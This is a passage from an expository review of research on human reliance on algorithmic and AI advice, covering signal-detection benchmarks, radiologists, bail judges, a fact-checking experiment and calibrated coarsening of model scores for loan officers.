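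Outcomes across many cases can reveal this kind of knowledge. Based on the records, only 2 of her 10 overrides in the strong cases should be correct, but 8 are. The later version of the benchmark accounts for such knowledge by including people's decisions in the evidence. An ideal person who sees the doctor's final decisions can always copy them, and so never does worse than the doctor, however the doctor reached them. But a decision only partly reflects what someone knows. If the doctor noticed the sign and accepted the model's answer anyway, her decision wouldn't show that she had seen it.

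This objection is weaker for most experiments than for most workplaces. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments tested lay people, who knew little about the case beyond what was on the screen. Professionals often know much more, so when a doctor overrides the model, the reason is more likely to be something missing from the data.

### When rejecting advice is risky for the person

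A person's actual payoffs may depend on the recommendation as well as the outcome. Lagziel and Tsodikovich's decision-maker, for example, preferred to share the blame for a mistake with the model. A judge who releases a defendant against a model's advice may face an audit if the defendant commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse people who personally lose more from a mistake if they made it against the model's advice.

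Suppose releasing a defendant who goes on to offend is four times as bad for society as jailing a harmless one. The judge should then release anyone with at most a 20% risk of offending. Now suppose that a mistake is twice as bad for her personally if she made it against the model's advice. If the model recommends jail, she will release only defendants with a risk of about 11% or less. If it recommends release, she will release anyone with a risk of up to about 33%. These thresholds apply to her estimate of the risk after she has seen the recommendation, so the difference between them reflects only a change in her preferences.

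Suppose a model recommends jailing a defendant, and the judge, after seeing the recommendation, puts his risk at 15%. Society's expected loss is 0.60 if she releases him and 0.85 if she jails him. Her own expected loss from releasing him is 1.20, so she follows the model. This is the right choice given her own losses, but she over-relies on the model by 0.25 when measured by society's.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that these preferences make people follow recommendations more often and make the final decisions worse for society. The judge's private information has less influence because she acts on it only when it is strong enough to outweigh the personal risk. In extreme cases, giving a recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. If a model recommended jail for a random half of the defendants with a 15% risk, the judge would learn nothing from it, but the average loss would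 rise from 0.60 to 0.725.

When the advice is informative, an extra personal penalty for mistakes made against it can do little harm. In the paper's main example, the person and the model each receive a different number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The model recommends the safe option when its number is above one half. With losses of 1 and 4 for the two kinds of mistake, the person's average loss is 0.40 without the recommendation and 0.20 with it. Doubling the personal penalty for mistakes against the advice raises the average loss only from 0.20 to 0.216.

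The extra penalty could also be psychological. In prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the recommendation sets the reference point, the person behaves exactly as if mistakes against the advice carried a larger penalty. Someone for whom losses weigh twice as much as gains would act like the judge in the example.

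Institutional pressure is often one-sided. If a released defendant offends, the mistake is visible, but nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Doctors are more likely to be sued for missing a disease than for ordering an unnecessary test. Some organisations may penalise every departure from the advice, including correct ones, so an employee could follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. The worker in *Barriers to AI Adoption* faced the opposite pressure, a penalty for relying on AI, so she had reason to reject advice she believed.

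A researcher can deal with this by calculating the benchmark twice, once with the institution's payoffs and once with the person's own. The first calculation measures how much the institution loses from her decisions, and the second measures whether she is making a mistake. If she falls far short of the first benchmark but meets the second, the institution should change its audits rather than her training.

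Researchers rarely observe personal costs, and they can explain almost any behaviour if they may assume any hidden cost. They therefore need separate evidence. For example, they could hide the model's recommendation from the auditors and check whether overrides become more common. Guo and colleagues' later method includes a calculation for tasks with unclear payoffs, which covers a wide range of scoring rules. But those rules depend only on the decision and the truth, so they leave out costs that depend on the recommendation.

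### What a rejected recommendation can show

Suppose a manager finds that a reviewer rejected a recommendation that turned out to be right. The reviewer may have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky, which happens to the ideal person in 12 of the 100 disagreements. She may have had good evidence that the model lacked, or a personal reason to avoid its advice. Or she may have underestimated the model, overestimated herself or failed to read the advice. The manager can't tell which explanation is right from the outcome of one case, and would learn more by asking what the reviewer knew at the time.

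A series of overrides is more informative. The ideal reviewer is right in 70% of her overrides, while someone who overrides at random is right in 40%. After 20 overrides each, the ideal reviewer has about a 95% chance of being right more than ten times, compared with about 13% for the random one. The manager needs to know which overrides were right and to compare reviewers on similar sentences, since overrides are more likely to be right where the model is weak.

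Even an excellent record of overrides doesn't prove that someone uses advice well. A reviewer who accepts all the strong sentences and overrides on only 10 of the 40 weak ones is right in 70% of her overrides, the same as the ideal reviewer. But she is right on only 64 of the 100 sentences, because she accepted the answers on the other 30 weak ones when she should have overridden them.

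## How people's decisions compare with the optimum

Researchers who work from past cases have to estimate how much evidence each person had. Psychologists who study perception avoid this by creating the evidence themselves. They program the advice, so they know how informative it is, and they can measure how well each person does alone. From those two figures they calculate the best that person could do with the advice.

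### The signal-detection benchmark

The calculation comes from *signal detection theory*, which describes how people choose between two answers when their evidence is unreliable. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) applied it to people sorting samples of a fictional mineral into an orange strain and a blue strain. Each sample was a picture of orange and blue dots. Each dot had a 52% chance of being orange in the orange strain and a 48% chance in the blue strain.

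Someone who looks at a picture gets an impression of how orange it is. The theory treats this impression as a number that varies from picture to picture. The numbers for each strain follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same spread but different centres. Two quantities then describe the person:

- *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Someone with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and someone with a d′ of 5 is almost never wrong.
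- The *cutoff* is the point on the scale above which she answers "orange". It is zero when it lies midway between the curves. A negative cutoff means that she needs less evidence to answer "orange".

In the first experiment, participants working alone answered "orange" for 82% of the orange samples and 14% of the blue ones. On a standard bell curve, 82% of the area lies below 0.92 and 14% lies below −1.08. The difference between those points, 2.00, is the sensitivity, d′. A person with that sensitivity and a cutoff of zero is right on 84% of samples.

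A cutoff of zero is best when the strains are equally common and both mistakes cost the same. An aid's answer changes the odds, so the person should then move her cutoff. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology article, gives the ideal position, where orange counts as the "signal" and ln is the natural logarithm:

cutoff = ln(odds against a signal, given the aid's answer) ÷ d′

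Bartlett and McCarley's aid had a d′ of 3 and was right on 93.3% of the samples of each strain. The odds are therefore 14 to 1 that its answer is right, and a person should override it only if her own evidence favours the other answer by more than 14 to 1. If her d′ is 2, she should move her cutoff to −1.32 when the aid answers "orange", which is the logarithm of 1/14 (−2.64) divided by her d′. When the aid answers "blue", she should move it to +1.32.

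Evidence strong enough to justify overriding the aid is rare. The aid alone gets 933 of 1,000 samples right. A person with the ideal cutoffs overrides it about 35 times, is right in 25 of those cases, and gets 949 samples right overall.

### Seven strategies

Bartlett and McCarley compared participants with seven strategies, from the best possible to the very crude:

- **Optimal weighting**: the person averages her evidence with the aid's and gives more weight to the more sensitive of the two.
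- **Uniform weighting**: she averages the two with equal weights.
- **Optimal contingent criterion**: she moves her cutoff by the ideal amount after the aid's answer.
- **No/no**: she answers "blue" only if she and the aid both judge the sample to be blue.
- **Best decides**: whichever of the two is more sensitive makes every decision.
- **Probability matching**: when they disagree, she follows the aid at random, as often as the aid is right overall.
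- **Coin flip**: when they disagree, she follows the aid half the time, at random.

The two weighting strategies require an aid that shows how strong its evidence is, while the others need only its answer. The next table gives the results for a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3, calculated with the paper's formulas. For example, the d′ for optimal weighting is the square root of 2² + 3². The last column shows how far each strategy's predicted d′ was above or below the participants' actual d′, averaged over the three experiments.

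| Strategy | d′ | Right answers | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 3.54 | 96.1% | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | 3.27 | 94.9% | 0.69 |
| No/no | 3.09 | 88.7% | 0.46 |
| Best decides | 3.00 | 93.3% | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.91 | 92.7% | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 88.7% | −0.27 |

The no/no strategy has a higher sensitivity (d′) than "best decides" but gets fewer answers right, because its biased cutoff leads to 21% of blue samples being called orange. Sensitivity measures how well someone separates the two strains, regardless of where they set the cutoff.

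### What the participants did

The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants, mostly young adults, recruited at Flinders University in Australia. After practising both ways, each person sorted 100 samples alone and 100 with the aid, and found out after every sample whether the answer was right. Participants were told that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. In the first and third experiments, the screen also showed the strength of the aid's evidence. In the third, participants gained 5 points for each right answer and lost 5 for each wrong one, which corresponds to β = 1 with no option of abstaining.

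The aid helped in every experiment, raising d′ by 0.54 on average. In the first experiment, accuracy rose from 84% to 90%, but participants would have been right on 93% of samples if they had copied the aid's answer every time.

Whether 90% counts as a success therefore depends on what it is compared with. Participants did better than people working alone, worse than the aid alone, and worse by a wider margin than an ideal person with the same eyesight and aid. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI also did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few of them involved advice from current language models.

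Participants also seem to have ignored the number showing the strength of the aid's evidence, which was the most useful information on the screen. "Orange 2.14" meant evidence of about 600 to 1, while "Orange 0.30" meant only 2.5 to 1. Participants didn't know these odds, but they did know that the aid was more likely to be right when the number was higher. Bartlett and McCarley point out that they could have used it by following a simple rule, such as overriding the aid only when the number was low. Yet the aid raised d′ by about as much in the two experiments that showed the number (0.48 and 0.58) as in the one that didn't (0.55). In her thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) also tried confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, and words combined with a position on the screen. People used the aid inefficiently with all of them.

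Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have skipped the figure to save effort. That could explain why they did worse than the two weighting strategies, but not why they did worse than the aid alone, since copying the aid's every answer would have taken less effort and scored higher.

### Better aids, larger shortfalls

If people give an aid too little weight, how much their performance suffers should depend on how good the aid is. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved performance, but people used them poorly compared with what was possible, while they used the 60% aid almost perfectly.

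The formula for the ideal cutoff explains this odd result. The next table again takes a person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84.1% of the time alone. The fourth column shows her accuracy if she always moves her cutoff half as far as she should. (These figures are calculations, not results from the experiment.)

| Aid's accuracy | Ideal cutoffs | Right answers, ideal shift | Right answers, half the shift |
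|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±0.20 | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| 85% | ±0.87 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| 96% | ±1.59 | 96.6% | 94.8% |

When an aid is 60% accurate, an ideal decision-maker gains only half a percentage point of accuracy by using it, so someone who ignores it loses almost nothing. Ignoring an aid that is 96% accurate loses more than 12 points, and even someone who moves her cutoff half as far as she should is less accurate than the aid alone. A high efficiency score with a weak aid therefore isn't evidence that people judged the aid well. They may have a fixed habit of discounting advice, which happens to suit a weak aid.

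*Leaving money on the table* (2026) varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid, and each of its 127 participants worked at one level of each. They fell short of the best strategy in every condition, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

A person should rely more on an aid when the task is hard because she has less evidence of her own. With a d′ of 1, she is right on 69% of samples when working alone. With the aid that is right 93.3% of the time, her ideal cutoffs are ±2.64 and she should override it on about 2 in 1,000 samples, so her best policy is practically the same as copying it. According to the study, people fall short of the optimum because they increase their reliance too little when the aid is better or the task is harder.

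### Too many overrides, or the wrong ones

The usual explanation for these results is that people move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. Earlier research had found the same pattern when experimenters changed how common signals were or the penalty for each mistake. In the 2017 experiments, the ideal cutoffs averaged −1.19 after "orange" and +1.19 after "blue". Bartlett and McCarley estimated that participants used −0.54 and +0.60, about half the ideal shift.

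But a shift in the average cutoff doesn't prove that people move a cutoff. Anyone who sometimes copies the aid will answer "orange" more often after the aid gives that answer, so a researcher who fits a cutoff to those answers will find that it has moved. Bartlett and McCarley compared two accounts of the same data. In one, participants moved their cutoffs by an amount estimated from the data. In the other, each participant who disagreed with the aid followed it with some fixed probability. The two accounts fitted almost equally well.

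They preferred the first account because the second fitted only if participants' rates of following the aid were spread evenly between never and always. They also ruled out probability matching, which came closest to predicting participants' sensitivity but implied much larger shifts towards the aid's answers than participants made.

These explanations imply different mistakes, so it matters which is correct. The next table compares an ideal person with two others who override the aid too often. As before, each person has a d′ of 2 and uses the 93.3% aid.

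| Person | Overrides in 1,000 samples | Correct overrides | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal cutoffs, ±1.32 | 35 | 25 | 94.9% |
| Cutoffs of ±0.57 | 99 | 45 | 92.3% |
| Overrides at random when she disagrees | 99 | 27 | 88.9% |

The person with cutoffs of ±0.57 overrides the aid on the 99 samples where her own evidence against it is strongest. Her only mistake is overriding it 99 times instead of 35, which loses her 2.6 percentage points. The person who overrides 99 samples at random loses another 3.4 points because she doesn't choose them by the strength of her evidence. She has both what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, from following the aid too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it in many cases where she had good reason not to.

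Telling the second person to trust the aid more would bring her close to the ideal. The same advice would also help the third person, but following the aid every time would get her to only 93.3%. To do better, she would have to learn to recognise when her own evidence is strong.

Participants in the 2017 experiments were right on about 90% of samples, between the last two rows. They would score in this range if they sometimes moved a cutoff and sometimes just deferred. The result could also come from large differences between participants, since people whose cutoffs hardly moved would pull down the average. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested directly whether people mix strategies. In two experiments, participants judged whether a signal was present from unreliable numerical readings, which were easier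 for some groups than for others. The best-fitting account was that people chose at random on each trial between two strategies, moving their cutoff too little and deferring to the aid some of the time.

The kinds of mistakes an aid makes could also affect when people follow it. In an online study by von Felten and colleagues, 46 lay people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever. One version of the diagnostic tool was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for people to adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice, and it reinforced their tendency to neglect how common each disease was. For her thesis, Bartlett compared the effects of an aid's false alarms and misses in a simulated baggage-screening task. Earlier studies had suggested that false alarms harmed people's performance more,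 but she found no evidence of this.

### Radiologists in an experiment

Sorting coloured dots is an artificial task, and the participants had no training and no professional reputation to defend. The task was also simpler in one respect, because the aid's errors were independent of the participant's. A program generated the aid's evidence separately from the dots in the picture. A radiologist and a model that look at the same X-ray share much of their evidence, so their errors are less likely to be independent.

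In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) varied whether the radiologists received an AI prediction for each case and whether they received contextual information that the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions didn't improve it on average.

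Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight (automation neglect), and they treated the predictions as independent of what they had already seen (correlation neglect). The dot experiments also found the first mistake. The second couldn't have appeared there, because the evidence really was independent.

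The two mistakes can offset each other or add up. Suppose a disease is present in half of the cases, the AI gives a case a 90% chance of disease, and its prediction already takes into account everything the radiologist can see. The right probability is then 90%, regardless of her own judgment. The next table shows what she would conclude if she combined her own judgment with the AI's prediction as independent evidence, first giving the prediction full weight and then half weight, which turns its odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1.

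| Her own estimate | Right answer | Independent, full weight | Independent, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 43% |

When she agrees with the AI, giving it too little weight almost cancels the double counting. When she disagrees, both mistakes lower her confidence in the AI's prediction, and it falls below 50%. If missing the disease and raising a false alarm are equally bad, she will override a prediction that has a 90% chance of being right. A study that looked only at her average confidence could miss this, because her errors matter most when she disagrees with the AI.

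Automation neglect also appears outside medicine. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, and finds the same neglect in its participants as in the radiologists' data.

The radiologists' mistakes are large enough to affect how hospitals should divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement gives most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. This result depends entirely on the radiologists' misuse of the predictions, so it would not hold if somebody could correct their mistakes.

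### Radiologists at work

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in everyday practice while a hospital system introduced an approved tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the tool on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it cleared.

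An ideal radiologist would also reject the tool's positive answers more often than its negative ones, so these figures don't necessarily show distrust of its warnings. Even a good tool is more likely to be wrong when it gives the rarer answer, which here is that the patient has a clot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the tool flags 90 of them along with 27 of the healthy patients. Then 77% of its 117 positive answers are right, compared with 99% of its negative ones.

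The radiologists also rejected fewer flags as they gained experience, going from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was better than they thought, or stopped checking it carefully. In the example, 23% of the flags are false, so someone who rejects 30% must be dismissing some real clots, while rejecting only 12% must mean accepting some false alarms. Nobody can say which year was closer to the optimum without knowing how often the real tool's flags are right.

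Patient mortality didn't change, which offers some reassurance, but many other things affect whether a patient dies, and the workload changed over the same period. The number of scans rose by 16%, and the number each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, while the time taken for a diagnosis stayed about the same. The hospital may have gained most in speed and volume, which a benchmark based only on right answers would not measure.

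Differences between individuals are harder to explain as good judgment. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the tool. If radiologists see similar patients and are about equally skilled, their ideal rejection rates should be similar, so some must be rejecting far too many flags or far too few. People's rates of following the aid varied just as widely in the dot experiments, which suggests that such differences persist even when everyone has the same aid and task.

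### Judges with a risk assessment

American judges often decide whether to release a defendant before trial or require cash bail. Some first see a risk score, such as the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risks that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Their decisions are hard to evaluate because researchers can't observe what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided differently.

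Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, deal with this by randomising which cases come with a recommendation. The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group, with these results:

| | Released, later offended | Released, did not offend |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without recommendation | 140 | 560 |
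| Judge with recommendation | 150 | 570 |

The judges with recommendations released 10 more people who went on to offend and 10 more who didn't. Because the groups were chosen at random, each should contain about the same number of harmless defendants, so those judges must have imposed bail on about 10 fewer of them. If releasing someone who offends is four times as bad as imposing bail on a harmless defendant, the recommendations made matters worse by about 4 × 10 − 10 = 30 units. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the people who had to post bail would otherwise have done.

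That knowledge is missing when researchers ask how the tool would perform alone. If the tool recommends releasing someone and the judges in both groups would impose bail, no case shows what would have happened after release. Ben-Michael and colleagues can then give only a range for the tool's performance, from the worst result the data allow to the best.

In a randomised trial with real cases, a tool's recommendations didn't measurably improve the accuracy of judges' decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with the tool would have made the decisions less accurate. A tool that is less accurate than the judge can still add information, so an ideal judge might have benefited from the recommendations. The judges in the trial may have had good reasons to set the tool's advice aside.

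Earlier evidence on such risk tools was contradictory. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe two before-and-after studies in which release without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no matching change in missed court dates or new crimes. In a third, missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crimes from 20% to 15%. In a fourth, missed court dates eventually rose. The places studied had adopted the tool as part of wider reforms, so the studies couldn't isolate its effect. The only earlier randomised trial found that releases without bail rose from 14% to 60%, but it combined the risk tool with phone reminders about court dates.

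### When the model sometimes gives no advice

When a model withholds some answers, people could treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in an experiment with lay people and hypothetical financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement.

Each of the eight decisions had two good options and two or three clearly inferior ones. Participants chose an option, saw advice written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time, while the other twice saw only "No advice available" between the third and sixth decisions. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether their answers were right. In the last two decisions, both groups received advice to switch to a good option they hadn't chosen.

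The 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest reacted differently from the other 340. The table shows how often each group accepted the advice in the last two decisions.

| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two reactions is statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident participants could be due to chance. Across all 455 people, the two changes almost exactly cancel, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that withholding advice had no effect. People's confidence predicted how they reacted better than their accuracy before seeing the advice, which didn't predict it at all.

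The model's silence appears to have prevented a decline in how often confident participants accepted corrections when their first answer was wrong. Those who always received advice accepted 57% of corrections before the groups' treatment diverged and 41% afterwards. Those who sometimes received no advice accepted 61% before and 67% afterwards. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, because confident people reported less effort when the model was sometimes silent. But they estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points by which acceptance differed between the groups. They also measured effort at the end, so people's willingness to accept advice may have influenced how much effort they reported.

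The advice given to the comparison group also complicates the result. On two decisions where the other group saw no advice, these participants were advised to choose the alternative good option, even if their own choice was already good. This pointless advice may have made them less patient. Wolczynski and colleagues found that people who had met more disagreement weren't less likely to accept advice later. That counts against this explanation, but the experiment had no group that received advice every time without these recommendations.

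Accepting more advice doesn't always bring people closer to the optimum, because someone who has already chosen a good option gains nothing by switching. Among confident participants, withholding some advice raised acceptance more when their first answer was wrong than when it was right, and exploratory results suggest that their final answers became more accurate. But even at the 67% rate, participants left a third of useful corrections unused, whereas an ideal participant who knew how good the advice was would have accepted all of them.

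The model also withheld advice at random, although participants were told that it would give advice when this was likely to help. A participant who believed this might have taken the lack of advice as a sign that her first answer was good enough, although the two were unrelated. People might react differently to a real system that withheld its weakest answers.

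## Choosing what to automate and what advice to show

If people depart from the ideal policy, the institution that gives them advice can take their habits into account. It can let the model decide some cases alone and send the others to a person. It can also choose whether to show that person the model's exact probability, a rougher version of it, a bare recommendation or nothing. Learning-to-defer methods address part of this problem, but they usually treat each expert's accuracy on a case as fixed. Her accuracy also depends on the advice she sees, because a confident prediction may inform her, mislead her or make her stop checking.

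### One curve for the person

Suppose a model gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose measuring only V(x), the chance that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. The model alone would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so the institution should automate a case when this is greater than V(x) and otherwise send it to a person.

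For an ideal person, V(x) is at least max(x, 1 − x), because she could always copy the model. Where a real person's V(x) is below that, she would do better to accept every answer. The next table uses estimates from the paper's fact-checking experiment.

| Model's probability that the statement is true (x) | Model alone | Person who sees x, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.73 | Model |
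| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Person |
| 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | Person |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | Person |
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Model |

People did better than the model when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range.

This comparison leaves out the person's effort. With the stated rewards used earlier, the institution should subtract c/(1 + β) from V(x) first. If β = 1 and c = 0.1, that is 0.05, and the statement at 0.65 goes to the model. Abstaining can change the policy even more. With β = 4 and r = 0, the threshold for answering is 80%. The people in the experiment beat the model only where they were right at most 69% of the time, so the institution would do better to leave all those statements unanswered than to enter a person's answer for every one. (She could still help if she knew which of her answers were reliable and abstained on the rest, but V(x) doesn't measure that.)

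How much the person should see depends on the shape of V. For example, if 80 statements each have a 24% probability of being true and another 110 each have 81%, then on average 57% of the 190 are true, so a screen that showed "57%" for every one would still be calibrated. By the values in the table, people who see the exact figures get about 145 right, and people who see "57%" get about 122. The exact figures do better because V is *convex*, meaning that it curves upwards, so the average of two points on the curve lies above the curve between them. When V is convex, exact figures are best for every case that goes to a person.

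V can also curve the other way if the figure shown strongly affects effort. Suppose a reviewer checks carefully when the screen shows 50% and is right 72% of the time, but relaxes when it shows 40% or 60% and is right only 65% of the time. If 40% and 60% are equally common, showing 50% instead of either raises her accuracy by seven points. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise model reduced people's effort so much that a less precise one led to better results.

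They call V a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that a designer can find the best policy from V and how often the model gives each probability. The designer doesn't need to know whether people distrust the model, overrate themselves or save effort, as long as V captures the effects.

### Testing the predictions

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and a link to a Google search. A right answer earned 35 cents, and accurate probability estimates raised the chance of winning another $20.

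People were right on 73.5% of statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the model. But they did better than the model when the model was unsure and worse when it was confident. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the model was certain were true than on statements it gave a 50% chance of being true.

From these answers, Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of several policies, then tested five policies on about 2,000 new people.

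| Who decides | What the person sees | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Person, every case | One of three figures: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Person, every case | The exact figure | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Model when confident, person otherwise | One average figure for all her cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
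| Model when confident, person otherwise | The exact figure | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the model and people produced almost all of the benefit. Once the model handled the cases where it was confident, showing people exact figures for the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. V is nearly flat in the range where people decide, so they do about as well with a rough figure as with an exact one. The policy without exact figures also automated slightly more cases. It took an average of 16 seconds of human time per statement, compared with 20 when exact figures were shown and 45 when people decided everything.

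Combining people's judgments with the model's would have added little here. A program given the exact figures and people's own probability estimates was right on 75.3% of statements, about the same as the best policy in the table. But people had already seen the model's figure when they made those estimates, which might have been more informative if they had worked without it.

### When the curve depends on the policy

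These predictions assume that V(x) is the same under every disclosure policy. A screen showing 70% must have the same effect whether the model's figure is exactly 70% or is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. The assumption holds for an ideal person whose evidence is independent of the model's given the truth. It also holds for someone who gives the figure too little weight, provided her mistake depends only on the figure she sees.

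The assumption can fail when the person and the model share evidence. Suppose a person always reaches exactly the same probability as the model. If the institution shows the model's exact figures, she is right half the time when the figure is 50%. But suppose the institution instead shows "50%" for a mixture of statements, half of which the model correctly gives a probability of 100% and half of which it correctly gives 0%. She reaches those same probabilities herself, so she is always right. V(0.5) is therefore 0.5 under the first policy and 1 under the second, and a designer who measured it using exact figures would badly underestimate her accuracy under the second.

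In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided estimates correlated only weakly with the model's (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones). Still, the one clear error in the predictions was in the direction that shared evidence would produce. People without advice were right 1.6 points more often than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the model were also slightly easier for them. This error is small, but it affects the estimated benefit of showing people exact figures. If people must decide every case, the first-stage data implied that exact figures would add 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. An institution weighing the predicted gain against the cost of the model would have considerably overestimated the benefit.

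The choice of policy is more reliable than the estimated size of the gain. Showing exact figures remains best even when V depends on the whole mixture behind a message, as long as people do at least as well on average when the institution separates a mixture as when it pools it.

The experiment also shows that treating people's accuracy as fixed can lead to wrong predictions. A designer using people's unaided answers would have predicted that those who saw three figures would be right on 61% of statements in the lowest band and 74% in the highest, but they were right on 73% and 78%.

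### Calibrated coarsening

Many institutions require a person to make every decision. Lenders, for example, remain liable for bad loans and may have to defend a refusal against a claim of discrimination. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose improving such decisions by replacing the model's score with a few bands with carefully chosen limits.

Suppose half of all applicants repay, and a loan officer judges that one applicant has a 40% chance of repaying. The model's score is 60% and already reflects everything she knows, so she should approve. But she treats the score as independent evidence and gives it half weight, as in the radiology example, and arrives at 45%. If the screen shows only "above 50%", and scores above 50% average 80%, she makes the same mistakes but arrives at 57% and approves. The message is true, and it works because it groups a weak score with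 stronger ones that she would have followed.

Grouping scores into bands can also do harm. If her own reading is 25% and the score is 95%, her estimate is 59% when she sees the exact score, so she approves, but 40% when she sees the band. The overall effect depends on how common each situation is.

Dreyfuss and Hoong show that with two bands, the best dividing line is often near the score at which someone who knew only the score would switch from refusing to approving. That score is 50% when both mistakes cost the same, and 80% when a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns. Moving the line changes which applicants get the favourable message and how many officers follow it. If a small move has little effect on who follows the message, and those who follow it have typical evidence, there is little reason to move the line away from that score.

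They tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience. After ten practice cases, each specialist judged 50 real past applications in random order, ten for each kind of advice, and earned 10 cents for every right decision. The model had all the information the specialists had.

| What the specialist saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 67.8% |
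| The exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The message based on a cutoff of 50 beat the exact score by 4.0 points, or 2.9 after adjusting for differences between applications, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it. The other two cutoffs gave no such benefit, so the gain came from the choice of cutoff and not just from simpler advice.

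Even so, the best result was far below the 82% that specialists would have reached by always following the score. They had no useful evidence beyond the model's, so an institution that was free to automate should have done so, and coarsening is useful here only when a person has to decide.

The fact-checkers did no better with three figures than with exact probabilities, and several differences between them and the specialists could explain this. The fact-checkers saw the average probability in each band, while the specialists saw which side of a line the score was on. The specialists' evidence also overlapped completely with the model's. With such overlap, a V measured with exact scores may not predict the effect of bands, so an institution whose staff and model read the same files should test the bands directly.

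Specialists also differed greatly in how they used advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's past decisions to estimate which of the three lines was best for that person. For 45% of specialists, it was a line other than 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that using these individual lines would add a further 2.5 points. The prediction comes from a statistical model fitted to about ten decisions per person for each kind of advice, so it needs a test on new decisions. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that tailoring policies to different kinds of fact-checker would gain little.

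### Recommendations that people may ignore

A recommendation can only improve a decision if it changes what the person does. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe this with *potential outcomes*, a method from the study of cause and effect that compares what would happen to the same case under different treatments. For each job applicant, a manager has three potential decisions: one if the model recommends hiring, one if it recommends rejection, and one if it makes no recommendation. Her responses fall into four types:

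- **Ignore**: she makes the same decision in all three situations.
- **Comply**: she does whatever the model recommends.
- **Defy**: she does the opposite of whatever it recommends.
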